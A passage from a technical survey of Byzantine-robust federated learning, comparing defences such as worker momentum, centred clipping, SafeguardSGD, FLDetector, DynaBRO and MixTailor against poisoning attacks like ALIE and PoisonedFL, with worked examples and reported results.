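If a client's noise is independent from round to round, its variance in the running average settles at

$$(1-\beta)^2\,(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\dots)\,\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2 .$$

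A constant push $b$ settles at $(1-\beta)(1+\beta+\beta^2+\dots)\,b = b$, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The table shows this for a push of a quarter of a standard deviation, the size ALIE used in the earlier example with 50 clients.

| $\beta$ | Rounds averaged, roughly | Standard deviation of honest noise | Constant push | Push divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $\sigma$ | $0.25\,\sigma$ | 0.25 |
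| 0.9 | 10 | $0.23\,\sigma$ | $0.25\,\sigma$ | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | $0.07\,\sigma$ | $0.25\,\sigma$ | 3.5 |

An attacker who knows about the momentum won't shift the updates this far. *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, for instance, computes its attacks from the mean and standard deviation of the honest clients' running averages. ALIE then shifts each parameter by a quarter of this reduced standard deviation, or $0.06\,\sigma$ when $\beta=0.9$. The malicious updates remain hard to detect, but the shift is less than a quarter as large.

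Combined with a suitable robust rule, momentum removes the permanent error. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds falls at a rate of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\frac fn\right)} ,$$

provided that $\beta$ moves closer to 1 as $T$ grows. Ignoring constant factors, training with five malicious clients out of 25 takes about six times as many rounds as training with 25 honest ones, since $1/25+5/25$ is six times $1/25$. The proof assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the same clients are malicious throughout.

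*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* extended the guarantee to several standard rules, including the median and the trimmed mean, for any malicious minority. Its proof relies on honest clients' running averages moving closer together as training proceeds, which leaves less spread for a robust rule to handle. In its experiments on three image datasets, momentum and robust rules each did poorly against some attacks when used alone.

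Momentum can't remove differences that come from the clients' data. Suppose honest clients send 2, 4, 5 and 9. If these numbers differ only because of random batches, the clients' running averages will approach the same value, but if they differ because of the clients' data, the averages will stay at 2, 4, 5 and 9. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) gives a bound with separate terms for noise and heterogeneity, and only the noise term contains the factor $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$.

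*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) adds that such differences make clients' momentum vectors drift apart, which can make the robust aggregation rule fail. Guarantees for momentum therefore still have to assume a limit on how much honest clients differ, as *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) points out.

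A high $\beta$ also makes updates out of date. At 0.99, a client's message depends heavily on gradients it computed for models from dozens of rounds ago. Karimireddy and colleagues corrected for this with a variant that computes each batch's gradient at both the current and the previous model. In theory, its error falls as $T^{-2/3}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) extends this variant with a double momentum that also reduces errors from compressing messages.

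### Centred clipping

In centred clipping, the aggregation rule that Karimireddy and colleagues paired with momentum, the server takes these steps.

1. It starts from $v$, the combined update of the previous round.
2. It computes how far each client's message $m_i$ is from $v$.
3. It shortens any difference longer than a limit $\tau$ to exactly that length.
4. It averages the differences and adds the result to $v$.

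In symbols,

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (m_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|m_i-v\|}\right).$$

Suppose five clients send 2, 4, 5, 9 and 100, where the 100 comes from a malicious client, the previous result was 4, and $\tau=3$. The differences from the previous result are −2, 0, 1, 5 and 96, and clipping reduces the last two to 3. The clipped differences average 1, so the new result is 5. If the malicious client sends −100 instead, its difference is clipped to −3 and the result is 3.8. Whatever it sends, the result stays between 3.8 and 5.

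The limit has to suit the data. With $\tau=100$, the server would clip nothing in the first case and return the plain average, 24. A poor starting point also leaves the result far off, since one pass from $v=50$ with $\tau=3$ reaches only 48.2. The server can repeat the steps within a round, but Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass is enough in practice, because the previous result is usually a good starting point.

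Their guarantee for the rule holds when up to 10% of clients are malicious. It contains a constant of 4,000, which they did not try to reduce, so it is a poor guide to accuracy in practice. *Resilient Averaging of Momentums* also objects that the proof requires the server to know the noise variance in advance.

Unlike the median, centred clipping uses every client's update, which helps when honest updates are skewed. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before, with 16 clients and no attacker. The median and the geometric median reached at most about 75% accuracy because they learned only the two most common digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean didn't have this problem.

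### Momentum on CIFAR-10

Karimireddy and colleagues then tested momentum under attack. They trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients for 100 passes over the data. The attacks were ALIE, IPM, label flipping and sign flipping (which they call bit flipping). The rules were the median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean, Krum and centred clipping, each tested with $\beta$ set to 0, 0.9 and 0.99.

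Without momentum, ALIE greatly reduced the accuracy of all five rules, including centred clipping. Momentum generally improved them, and $\beta=0.99$ made training more stable. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every case and came close to attack-free accuracy against ALIE and IPM. These 2021 results come from as few as two runs per setting and from clients with similar data. *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, from November 2026, still has clients send momentum and combines it with the geometric median.

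The paper is inconsistent about how many clients were malicious. The main text gives 11 for IPM and five for the other attacks, while the appendix gives 11 for all of them. The appendix also reports that ALIE shifted each parameter by 1.06 standard deviations, which matches 11 malicious clients, whereas five would give 0.25. The ALIE test was therefore probably much harder than the main text suggests.

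### SafeguardSGD

Momentum gives older gradients less and less weight. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes SafeguardSGD, in which the server adds up each client's gradients with equal weight and expels clients whose totals drift too far. The method relies on a constant push accumulating faster than random noise. After $t$ rounds, an honest client's noise adds up to about $\sigma\sqrt t$ per parameter, while an attacker's constant push of $0.25\,\sigma$ per round adds up to $0.25\,\sigma t$. The two totals are equal after 16 rounds, but after 400 rounds the attacker's is five times as large.

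The server keeps two totals for each client, one over a short window and one over a long window. For each window, it finds a reference client whose total is close to those of more than half of the clients, and it expels any client whose total is too far from the reference. It then averages the remaining clients' gradients. In the tests, the windows lasted 500 and 3,000 rounds, and each total restarted from zero when its window ended. Restarting stops a client from behaving well for a long time and then using all its accumulated allowance for deviation at once. Expulsion can be permanent, or the server can readmit everyone at the end of each long window, which helps clients that had only a temporary fault.

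Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them malicious. Training on the honest gradients alone reached 91.7% accuracy. Zeno, one of the rival defences, scores each gradient by how much it lowers the loss on a small batch of the server's data. Krum can't tolerate four malicious clients out of ten, so the table shows its results with three.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | SafeguardSGD | Median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
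|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 33.4 |
| Sign flipping | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 22.4 |
| Label flipping | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 | 79.3 | 77.3 |

The ALIE result is good evidence that memory helps detect malicious clients. After 100 rounds, the totals of any two honest clients were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while those of an honest and a malicious client were at least 12.5 apart. These figures fit the ratio of about 2.2 between the two distances that the calculation above predicts for the test's shift of 0.3 standard deviations. The server had expelled all four malicious clients by round 150.

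The other rows are weaker evidence. SafeguardSGD expelled no clients under label flipping or old gradients, so it was averaging all ten, and these attacks did little harm. Under sign flipping, plain averaging reached 81.4% accuracy, more than any of the rival defences. Krum and the geometric median, as implemented here, each returned a single client's gradient computed from only ten images, and neither used momentum. An attack designed to stay just under SafeguardSGD's thresholds lowered its accuracy to 89.3%.

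Karimireddy and colleagues found that SafeguardSGD expels a client only from the round after its total looks wrong, so every malicious client can get one update into the model. In their test, four of ten clients sent random numbers with a standard deviation of $10^8$. This ruined the model trained with SafeguardSGD at once, while centred clipping withstood the attack. Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that the server catches such extreme gradients with a separate check, and this check would be easy to add.

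Karimireddy and colleagues also object that SafeguardSGD's proof assumes noise has a strict upper limit, which excludes even the normal distribution. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reply in a footnote that the proof only needs very large noise to be sufficiently rare. Another objection is that the thresholds need tuning for each attack. This applies less to the revised version of SafeguardSGD, which sets them automatically from the distances between clients' totals.

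### FLDetector

Allen-Zhu and colleagues look for totals that drift apart. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, check whether each client's latest update follows from its previous one. An honest client's gradient changes between rounds only because the model has changed, so the server can predict it:

$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t-w_{t-1}).$$

Here $\hat H^t$ estimates the curvature of the loss, which determines how much gradients change when the model changes. The server computes it from the last ten changes in the model and in the combined update, and uses the same estimate for every client.

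Suppose the model has one parameter, the curvature is 2, and the parameter has just moved from 1.0 to 0.9. If an honest client's last gradient was 3, the server predicts that its next will be $3+2\times(-0.1)=2.8$, which is what the client sends. A client that flips the sign of its gradient sent −3 last time, so the server predicts −3.2, but the client sends −2.8, and the prediction is off by 0.4.

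The server divides each client's prediction error by the sum of all clients' errors in that round and averages the results over ten rounds to get the client's suspicion score. It then runs a statistical test to check whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, the server splits the clients into two groups and restarts training without the higher-scoring one. Detection starts in round 50 because the first few dozen rounds can be unstable.

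Zhang and colleagues made 28% of the clients malicious and gave honest clients moderately different data. The table shows results with the median as the aggregation rule. They used ALIE to plant a backdoor, and its success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Fang attack, no detection | Fang attack, FLDetector | ALIE backdoor success, no detection | ALIE backdoor success, FLDetector |
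|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97.6% | 69.5% | 97.4% | 100% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.8% | 27.8% | 65.9% | 95.2% | 1.8% |
| FEMNIST handwriting | 64.4% | 14.3% | 63.2% | 59.6% | 1.6% |

Detection wasn't always perfect. Against ALIE on CIFAR-10, the server missed two of the 28 malicious clients and removed about 11 of the 72 honest ones. The median could tolerate the two that remained, but a single malicious client can corrupt plain averaging. In a model-replacement attack on the digits, FLDetector missed about three malicious clients, and the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time under plain averaging.

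The theoretical support for FLDetector is weaker. Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that clients who flip the sign of their updates in every round have higher expected suspicion scores than honest ones. But the proof assumes that the malicious client's previous update was honest, which is true only in the first round of an attack. A client that flips every time produces a much smaller prediction error than the proof implies, as in the example above, so the support for FLDetector comes from its experiments.

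In those experiments, every client took part in every round. If a server samples 10 of 100 clients per round, a client returns after ten rounds on average, so the server has to predict that client's update across a much larger change in the model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) later found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients when clients' data differed, and *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) says that existing detection methods often mistake honest clients for malicious ones in complex settings.

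### How far back each defence looks

| Defence | What it remembers | How far back | What happens to a suspicious client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker momentum | A running average for each client | About 10 rounds at $\beta=0.9$, 100 at $\beta=0.99$ | The aggregation rule limits its influence |
| Centred clipping | The previous combined update, but nothing about individual clients | One round directly | The server shortens its difference from the previous result |
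| SafeguardSGD | Two totals for each client | Up to 500 and 3,000 rounds in the tests | The server expels it, permanently or until a reset |
| FLDetector | Each client's last update and recent prediction errors | 10 rounds | The server removes it and restarts training |

A defence that remembers more rounds can detect smaller pushes. A constant push of $b$ standard deviations per round adds up to more than the accumulated noise after about $1/b^2$ rounds, which is 16 rounds for a push of 0.25 and 400 for a push of 0.05. SafeguardSGD's windows are long enough to catch the smaller push, but in a running average with $\beta=0.99$ that push would still be smaller than the noise from honest clients.

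What FLDetector measures matters more than the length of its memory. If a malicious client adds exactly the same vector to its honest gradient every round, that vector appears in both the prediction and the update and cancels out. The client's prediction error is therefore the same as an honest client's, even though the sum of its updates drifts steadily away. If a client instead adds fresh random noise each round, its updates are hard to predict, but the noise largely cancels in the sum. SafeguardSGD is thus better suited to catching the first client, and FLDetector the second.

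## Attacks that exploit a defence's memory

Remembering what clients did is useful only if their past behaviour helps predict what they will do next. An attacker can make past behaviour a poor guide by changing which clients misbehave. It can also disguise malicious updates by keeping them close to the server's reference point, or by making them so consistent that they look honest. Past behaviour also becomes less reliable as a guide when honest clients' data change.

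### When the malicious clients keep changing

In the earlier example with 600 clients, a server that kept records could detect the attack because no more than 60 different clients ever sent the odd gradient $w-6$. Suppose instead that the attacker controls a new random set of 60 clients in each round. About ten of them send $w-6$ each time, so after 20 rounds about 170 different clients have sent it, the same number as when everyone is honest. The records now look the same in both problems, so no method can tell whether the best model is 0.1 or 0. Karimireddy and colleagues use this idea to show that convergence is impossible if the malicious clients can change in every round.

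Far fewer changes are enough to defeat worker momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients. Dorfman and colleagues show this with three clients, only one of which is malicious at any time. With $\beta=0.99$, the running average covers about 100 rounds, and the clients take turns of about 33 rounds at being malicious. A client computes honest gradients again once its turn ends, but the bias in its running average decays slowly. About half of it remains when the client's next turn starts 67 rounds later, since $0.99^{67}\approx 0.51$.

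All three running averages are therefore always biased in the same direction, even though two of the three clients are honest in every round. No robust rule can recover the honest direction from them. The number of times the malicious client must change is proportional to only $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. In a simulation with two parameters and 3,000 rounds, 90 changes were enough to stop momentum with $\beta=0.99$ from reaching the best solution, and stronger attacks left larger errors. When the same client was malicious throughout, the final error did not grow with the strength of the attack.

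SafeguardSGD, which expels clients whose gradient totals drift apart, copes with changes only if they happen to coincide with its resets.

### DynaBRO

Dorfman and colleagues' own method, DynaBRO (2024), collects the evidence it needs within a single round. Each client computes several gradients for the same model, and averaging them reduces the noise that could hide a malicious client. A large fixed number of gradients per round would work but take a great deal of computation, so the server varies the number at random.

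1. The server draws a number $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Each client computes $2^J$ gradients from separate random batches.
3. The server applies a robust rule three times: to one gradient from each client, to each client's average over half of its gradients, and to each client's average over all of them.
4. It combines the three results into

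$$g = \hat g_1 + 2^J\left(\hat g_{2^J} - \hat g_{2^{J-1}}\right),$$

where $\hat g_N$ is the robust result when each client averages $N$ gradients.

The factor $2^J$ makes up for how rarely the server draws a large $J$. On average, the differences add up to $(\hat g_2-\hat g_1)+(\hat g_4-\hat g_2)+\dots$, and everything cancels except the last and most accurate result. For 1,000 rounds, the longest average covers 512 gradients per client. The bias of $g$ is therefore as small as if every client had computed 512 gradients in every round, although each client computes fewer than 15 per round on average. However, this method increases the random variation in $g$.

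The multiplication can also amplify an attack by a client that turns malicious partway through a round. Such a client can corrupt one average more than the other, and with $J=7$ the server multiplies the difference by 128. If the two averages differ by more than noise from honest clients would explain, DynaBRO's fail-safe check discards both and uses only $\hat g_1$.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is then at most of order

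$$\nu\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{T}} + \nu^2\gamma\,\frac{D}{T},$$

where $\nu$ is the largest possible noise in an honest gradient, $\gamma = 2\kappa + 1/n$ depends on the robust rule and the number of clients, and $D$ is the number of rounds in which identities change. If $D$ grows like $\sqrt T$, both terms shrink at the same rate, which explains the limit on changes given earlier. If identities change in a constant share of rounds, the second term never disappears.

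$D$ counts only rounds in which identities change while the clients are still computing. Changes between rounds do no harm, because the server keeps no information about individual clients from one round to the next. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, in which each client contributes only one noisy gradient before the identities change.

The theory assumes that the noise has an upper limit known in advance and that honest clients have similar data. Dorfman and colleagues say that applying the method directly to clients with different data gives poor guarantees. They also present a version that doesn't require knowing the share of malicious clients, but it tolerates fewer changes. They leave open whether that loss is unavoidable.

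### Switching identities in practice

Dorfman and colleagues trained a model on the MNIST handwritten digits with 17 clients, eight of them malicious. A new random group of eight became malicious every $K$ rounds. The malicious clients flipped the signs of their gradients, and the server used a trimmed mean. Momentum with $\beta=0.99$ failed at $K=100$, while momentum with $\beta=0.9$ still worked well at $K=20$. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable from $K=5$ upwards.

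These results fit the length of each memory, which is about 100 rounds for $\beta=0.99$ and ten for $\beta=0.9$. When a new group takes over, on average only about five of the 17 clients are honest both before and after the change. The running averages of the other 12 mix honest and flipped gradients for a while, so clean averages are a minority. With $\beta=0.99$, this lasts about as long as the 100 rounds between changes.

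The break-off point also depends on the attack. Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ still did reasonably well at $K=5$ when the malicious clients used ALIE, which shifts updates slightly within the spread of honest updates, and the server used the geometric median.

In a test on the CIFAR-10 photographs, each of 25 clients had a fixed chance in every round of turning malicious for a set number of rounds. Malicious clients sent the average honest message, reversed and scaled down, and the server used the median. In the mildest setting, the chance was 1% and clients stayed malicious for ten rounds. About a tenth of the clients were malicious at a time, and momentum with $\beta=0.9$ did slightly better than DynaBRO. One of the other two settings raised the chance to 5%, and the other raised the duration to 50 rounds. In both, a third or more of the clients were malicious on average, more than half were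 malicious in some rounds, and DynaBRO did much better than momentum.

All methods used the same total number of gradients, which makes the comparison fair because DynaBRO needs more per step. However, the experiments left out the fail-safe check, so they don't show how well it works.

### Attacking the reference point of centred clipping

Centred clipping stores only the previous round's combined update, and it limits how far any client's message can differ from it. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) showed that this reference point can help the attacker. Clients can work it out from successive versions of the shared model if they know the server's step size.

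Attacks such as ALIE add a harmful shift to the current honest average. If the result lies too far from the server's reference point, centred clipping shortens the whole difference, including the harmful part. Özfatura and colleagues argue that the rule's success against ALIE depends on the attacker starting from a different point than the one the server measures from. Their attack starts from the server's reference point instead, so it can use the entire permitted distance for the harmful shift.

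Clipping limits the length of the difference between a message and the reference point, but not its direction. The attack therefore shifts the message roughly at right angles to the reference point, which changes the direction of training without obviously reversing it. In tests with a clipping limit of 1, the malicious messages were more closely aligned with the previous combined update than the honest average was, so a check that compared messages with that update would have rated the honest clients as more suspicious.

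Momentum makes the attack more consistent because it slows changes in the reference point and in the shifts computed from it. Özfatura and colleagues measured the same effect for ALIE. The cosine similarity between its shifts in successive rounds, where 1 means an identical direction, averaged 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with $\beta=0.99$. When they reversed ALIE's shift in every second round, a model trained with a trimmed mean converged normally, so ALIE's damage in that test came from shifts accumulating over many rounds.

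The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and similar data on every client. The limit for centred clipping was 1.

| Accuracy (%) | ALIE, $\beta=0.9$ | New attack, $\beta=0.9$ | ALIE, $\beta=0.99$ | New attack, $\beta=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | 80.1 | 46.2 | 84.6 | 48.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 71.8 | 61.9 | 82.9 | 65.9 |
| Geometric median | 32.3 | 43.3 | 72.3 | 52.6 |

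Centred clipping was the best of the three rules against ALIE, but at $\beta=0.99$ it was the worst against the new attack. At $\beta=0.99$, accuracy fell from 85.1% with one malicious client to 79.6% with two and 65.9% with three. When clients' data differed, five malicious clients reduced accuracy to 26.4% under centred clipping and 49.3% under the trimmed mean.

The main tests gave the attacker access to the honest updates, but a version of the attack that used only the previous combined update to choose the direction of its shift was also effective. Özfatura and colleagues dispute the claim that centred clipping works equally well with any clipping limit. With $\beta=0.99$, unevenly distributed data and a limit of 0.1, the model failed to train properly even without an attacker.

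Their remedy makes the reference point unpredictable. The server divides the clients into small, partly random groups and processes the groups in sequence, moving the reference point after each one. With $\beta=0.9$, this brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to the level without an attack. The tests used the same attacks as before, none of which is adapted to the grouping. Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge that under ALIE, malicious clients may still land in the same group and partly collude.

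### PoisonedFL

To find out why many attacks do little lasting damage, Xie and colleagues, who designed PoisonedFL, measured how often malicious updates changed from increasing a parameter in one round to decreasing it in the next. On MNIST with a trimmed mean, the Fang attack reversed about 10% of parameters per round during the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later the attack reversed more than 40% per round, and the model recovered. MPAF, an attack in which fake clients pull the model towards a random model, always reversed more than 35%.

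These reversals greatly reduce the attack's cumulative effect. By a rough calculation, 6,000 equal pushes typically leave a net displacement of about 95 pushes if the direction has a 40% chance of reversing each round, compared with 6,000 if it never changes. Honest training counteracts the displacement in both cases, but has much less to correct when the direction reverses.

PoisonedFL chooses a random direction at the start and keeps it throughout training. Moving any model far enough in a random direction ruins it, so the attacker doesn't need to know which direction is worst. If the shared model stops moving in the chosen direction, the server is probably filtering out the malicious updates, so the attacker makes them smaller. The attacker can make this adjustment using only the shared models that the server sends to every client, without honest updates, private data or knowledge of the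 defence.

Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, the FEMNIST handwriting set and Purchase, a set of shopping records with 100 classes. They added 240 fake clients to 1,200 honest ones, so 17% of all clients were malicious. For each defence, the table compares PoisonedFL with the most damaging of seven other attacks. Five of those seven had the advantage of access to every honest update. FLCert trains several models on separate groups of clients and takes a majority vote.

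| Error rate (%) | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, strongest other attack | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, strongest other attack | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 45.0 | 90.0 | 11.1 | 17.0 | 73.6 |
| Median | 34.5 | 61.0 | 90.0 | 16.7 | 50.2 | 70.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 67.7 | 90.0 | 8.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| Clipping to a fixed length | 35.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 8.3 | 26.0 | 70.7 |
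| FLTrust | 34.8 | 46.5 | 88.8 | 21.5 | 65.2 | 67.3 |
| FLAME | 37.5 | 43.3 | 80.1 | 12.3 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| FLCert | 37.9 | 61.6 | 90.0 | 18.3 | 40.1 | 43.6 |
| FLDetector | 34.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

An error rate of 90% on CIFAR-10 is no better than random guessing among its ten classes. On MNIST, PoisonedFL raised these defences' error rates from below 5% to between 75% and 90%. It did less damage on Purchase, especially against FLAME, and the Fang attack harmed the trimmed mean more than PoisonedFL did on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, even 60 fake clients broke every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

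Several filters let many of the malicious updates through. On Purchase, about 32% passed Multi-Krum and 44% passed FLAME. FLTrust gave malicious updates slightly more weight on average than honest ones.

FLDetector, which removes clients whose updates are hard to predict from their earlier ones, classified all the fake clients as honest. After detection, the server retrained with the median, and the error on Purchase was 99.4%, compared with 70.5% for the median alone. This suggests that FLDetector also removed honest clients, whose updates were less predictable than those of the fake clients.

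An attack can push in the same direction every round and still fail. Özfatura and colleagues found that ALIE's shifts are also very consistent, but ALIE hardly raised the error under most of the defences in Xie and colleagues' tests. Cancellation between rounds therefore can't explain the weakness of every earlier attack. ALIE's shift of 0.74 standard deviations may have been too small.

### Attempts to stop it

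Xie and colleagues tried three countermeasures of their own. The first, the detector for unchanging directions mentioned earlier, fails once the attacker reverses a few signs at random. The second looks for clients whose updates are unusually similar, because all the fake clients send the same update in a given round. It worked at first but failed once the attacker added enough random noise to each copy, even though the researchers had given it the number of fake clients. The third rescales the model's total change since the start of training to a fixed length. This reduced the error, but the error remained high because rescaling doesn't alter the direction of that change.

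Only one of the eight published defences, FLDetector, keeps a record of each client. The tests leave out worker momentum and SafeguardSGD, even though SafeguardSGD's running totals should reveal an attacker who pushes in the same direction every round. Reversing a few signs each round would barely change such a total. But honest clients with unusual data also have totals that drift away from the rest, and the server in these tests sampled only a tenth of the clients each round, so evidence about any one client would build up slowly.

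Palit (2025) cites PoisonedFL as a reason to give defences memory and the ability to adapt. Several recent defences do this with reputation scores. In *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for vehicles that classify road conditions, a client's score rises after each update the server judges good and falls after each it judges bad. The server permanently excludes clients whose scores fall too low. Using a running score protects honest clients from exclusion over a single odd update, and an upper limit prevents attackers from building up an unlimited score.

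The sizes of the reward and the penalty determine how much misbehaviour the server tolerates. If a good update earns one point and a bad one costs two, a client can send a bad update every third round without its score falling overall. *FLARE* (2025) addresses such on-and-off attackers by letting reputations decay and tracking behaviour over time, so a client can't easily rebuild trust between attacks.

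*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a system that judges whole rounds instead of individual updates. After a bad round, every client that took part loses reputation, and the server becomes less likely to select it again. Honest clients regain reputation by taking part in good rounds, while attackers are expected to keep appearing in bad ones.

Reputation scores are based on the results of a check. PoisonedFL adjusts its updates to get past such checks, and if it succeeds, its fake clients earn good reputations. Nothing in the three descriptions suggests that a score would catch an attack that its own check had missed.

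An expelled client may also return under a new identity, which erases its record. *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that an identification scheme prevented expelled clients from rejoining. Such a scheme works only after detection, so a server also needs to control who can enrol. Xie and colleagues say their attack is harder among banks or hospitals, which usually verify one another before training together. It is a greater threat to systems open to any phone, because an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop.

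### Honest clients whose data change

A client's data can change for innocent reasons, such as new machines in a factory. This is called concept drift. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, Alhelou, Singh and Wang studied it in a system that detects intrusions on industrial networks. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of intrusions detected and has a maximum of 1.

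With no attacker present, drift in two of the five clients lowered the score from 0.837 to 0.712 when the data changed gradually over six rounds, and to 0.689 when they changed suddenly. Alhelou and colleagues then used statistical tests to compare each client's current data with its original data. Clients that had drifted trained for longer and received less weight, which raised the score to 0.825 for gradual drift and 0.819 for sudden drift.

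These tests need access to the clients' private data, so in a real system the clients would have to run them. A malicious client could then report drift to explain its strange updates.

Alhelou and colleagues used the tests only during development. The version they installed on five small computers switches the server from plain averaging to Krum if any client's vector of model parameters is unusually long. It responds to drift and attacks in the same way. With two malicious clients and drift in two clients, one of them also malicious, the average score was 0.828, but the trial lasted only four rounds and the first had no attack.

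Filtering out drift may keep the score high for a few rounds, but if a factory's normal traffic has changed permanently, a server that keeps rejecting the factory's updates will never learn the new pattern. The length check can also miss sign flipping.

A longer memory wouldn't resolve the confusion and could make it worse. With $\beta=0.99$, a client's running average still gives 37% of its weight to gradients from before its data changed, even 100 rounds after the change. FLDetector would predict the client's first updates after a sudden change poorly. In SafeguardSGD, a lasting change would make the client's accumulated gradients drift away from those of the other clients, just as a constant malicious push would.

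### How long to remember

Suppose clients keep the same behaviour for $K$ rounds at a time, whether the changes come from an attacker or from drift. A memory much longer than $K$ mixes old behaviour with new. But by the earlier calculation, a malicious push of $b$ standard deviations per round stands out only after about $1/b^2$ rounds. The server can therefore detect a push reliably only if

$$\frac{1}{b^2} \lesssim K, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b \gtrsim \frac{1}{\sqrt K}.$$

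Pushes smaller than about 0.1 standard deviations escape detection if the clients' behaviour stays the same for 100 rounds, and the limit rises to about 0.22 if it stays the same for only 20. A long memory catches smaller pushes but relies on stable behaviour, so an operator who expects frequent changes has to accept a short memory and miss those pushes.

DynaBRO partly avoids this choice by collecting many gradients before behaviour has time to change, but this takes more computation. Like momentum, it can't remove the differences that come from clients' data.

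## Choosing the aggregation rule at random

In the defences described so far, the server tries to work out what clients are doing. It can also make its own behaviour hard to predict by drawing an aggregation rule at random each round. An attacker who has tailored an attack to one rule will then often face a different one.

### The draw as a game

Suppose the server has two rules and the attacker has two attacks. The table gives the accuracy that each attack costs, in percentage points.

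| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 40 | 5 |
| Attack B | 5 | 30 |

If the attacker knows that the server always uses rule 1, it chooses attack A and the server loses 40 points. If the server always uses rule 2, the attacker chooses attack B and the server loses 30 points. The server therefore loses at least 30 points if it always uses the same rule and the attacker knows which one.

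Now suppose the server draws rule 1 with probability $p$ in each round, and the attacker knows $p$ but not the result of the draw. The expected losses are

$$\text{A: } 40p+5(1-p)=5+35p, \qquad \text{B: } 5p+30(1-p)=30-25p .$$

Both attacks cause the same loss, about 19.6 points, at $p=5/12$. At any other value of $p$, one of them causes a larger loss. With equal odds, for instance, attack A causes a loss of 22.5 points.

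The benefit shrinks if the attacker finds an attack C that does 25 points of damage against both rules. The server can still limit the worst-case damage to 25 points, rather than 30, by choosing any $p$ between 1/5 and 4/7, which keeps the damage from A and B at 25 or less. It can't get below 25, because C does the same damage whichever rule the server draws.

These calculations assume that losses average across rounds, so that an attack which succeeds in 5/12 of the rounds does 5/12 of the damage. This understates the damage if one bad round can ruin the model. With $p=5/12$, there is a 99.5% chance that rule 1 is used against attack A at least once in ten rounds. The average can also overstate the damage, since honest training may repair the model in the rounds when the attack fails.

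### MixTailor

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues built MixTailor (2022) on this idea, giving every rule in the pool an equal chance of being chosen. They assume that no single round can change accuracy much, and leave more damaging attacks to future work. They didn't design the method to stop backdoors.

Their guarantee depends on how many rules an attack defeats. A rule counts as defeated if its expected result points away from the true gradient. If the pool has $M$ rules and the attack defeats $q$ of them, MixTailor withstands the attack when

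$$\frac{M}{q} > 1+\frac{\lambda L}{\beta} .$$

Here $\beta$ is the smallest inner product between the true gradient and any surviving rule's result, and $\lambda L$ limits how negative that inner product can be for a defeated rule. The surviving rules contribute at least $(M-q)\beta$ in total and the defeated ones at worst $-q\lambda L$, so the condition keeps the average's inner product with the true gradient positive. If $\lambda L=3\beta$, the pool needs more than four rules for every one that the attack defeats.

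The test pool had 64 rules, with 16 versions each of Krum, the median, the geometric median and Bulyan that differed in how they measured distance. The pool was less varied than its size suggests, because the coordinate-wise median doesn't use distances between updates, and Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues themselves say that variants with the same structure take the same effort to attack.

Two of the 12 clients were malicious. They used IPM at a small scale meant to defeat Krum and at a large scale meant to defeat the median. On the MNIST digits, MixTailor came within one percentage point of averaging only the honest gradients at both scales. It always beat the worst rule in its pool, but under each attack another rule in the pool did better. This is expected from the game, because a server that knew which attack was coming would use the best rule against it.

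In a harder test on MNIST, the attacker tried four scales each round and used the most damaging one. MixTailor reached about 92% accuracy, compared with 85–87% for the median, 83–85% for Krum and 97.6% for averaging only the honest gradients.

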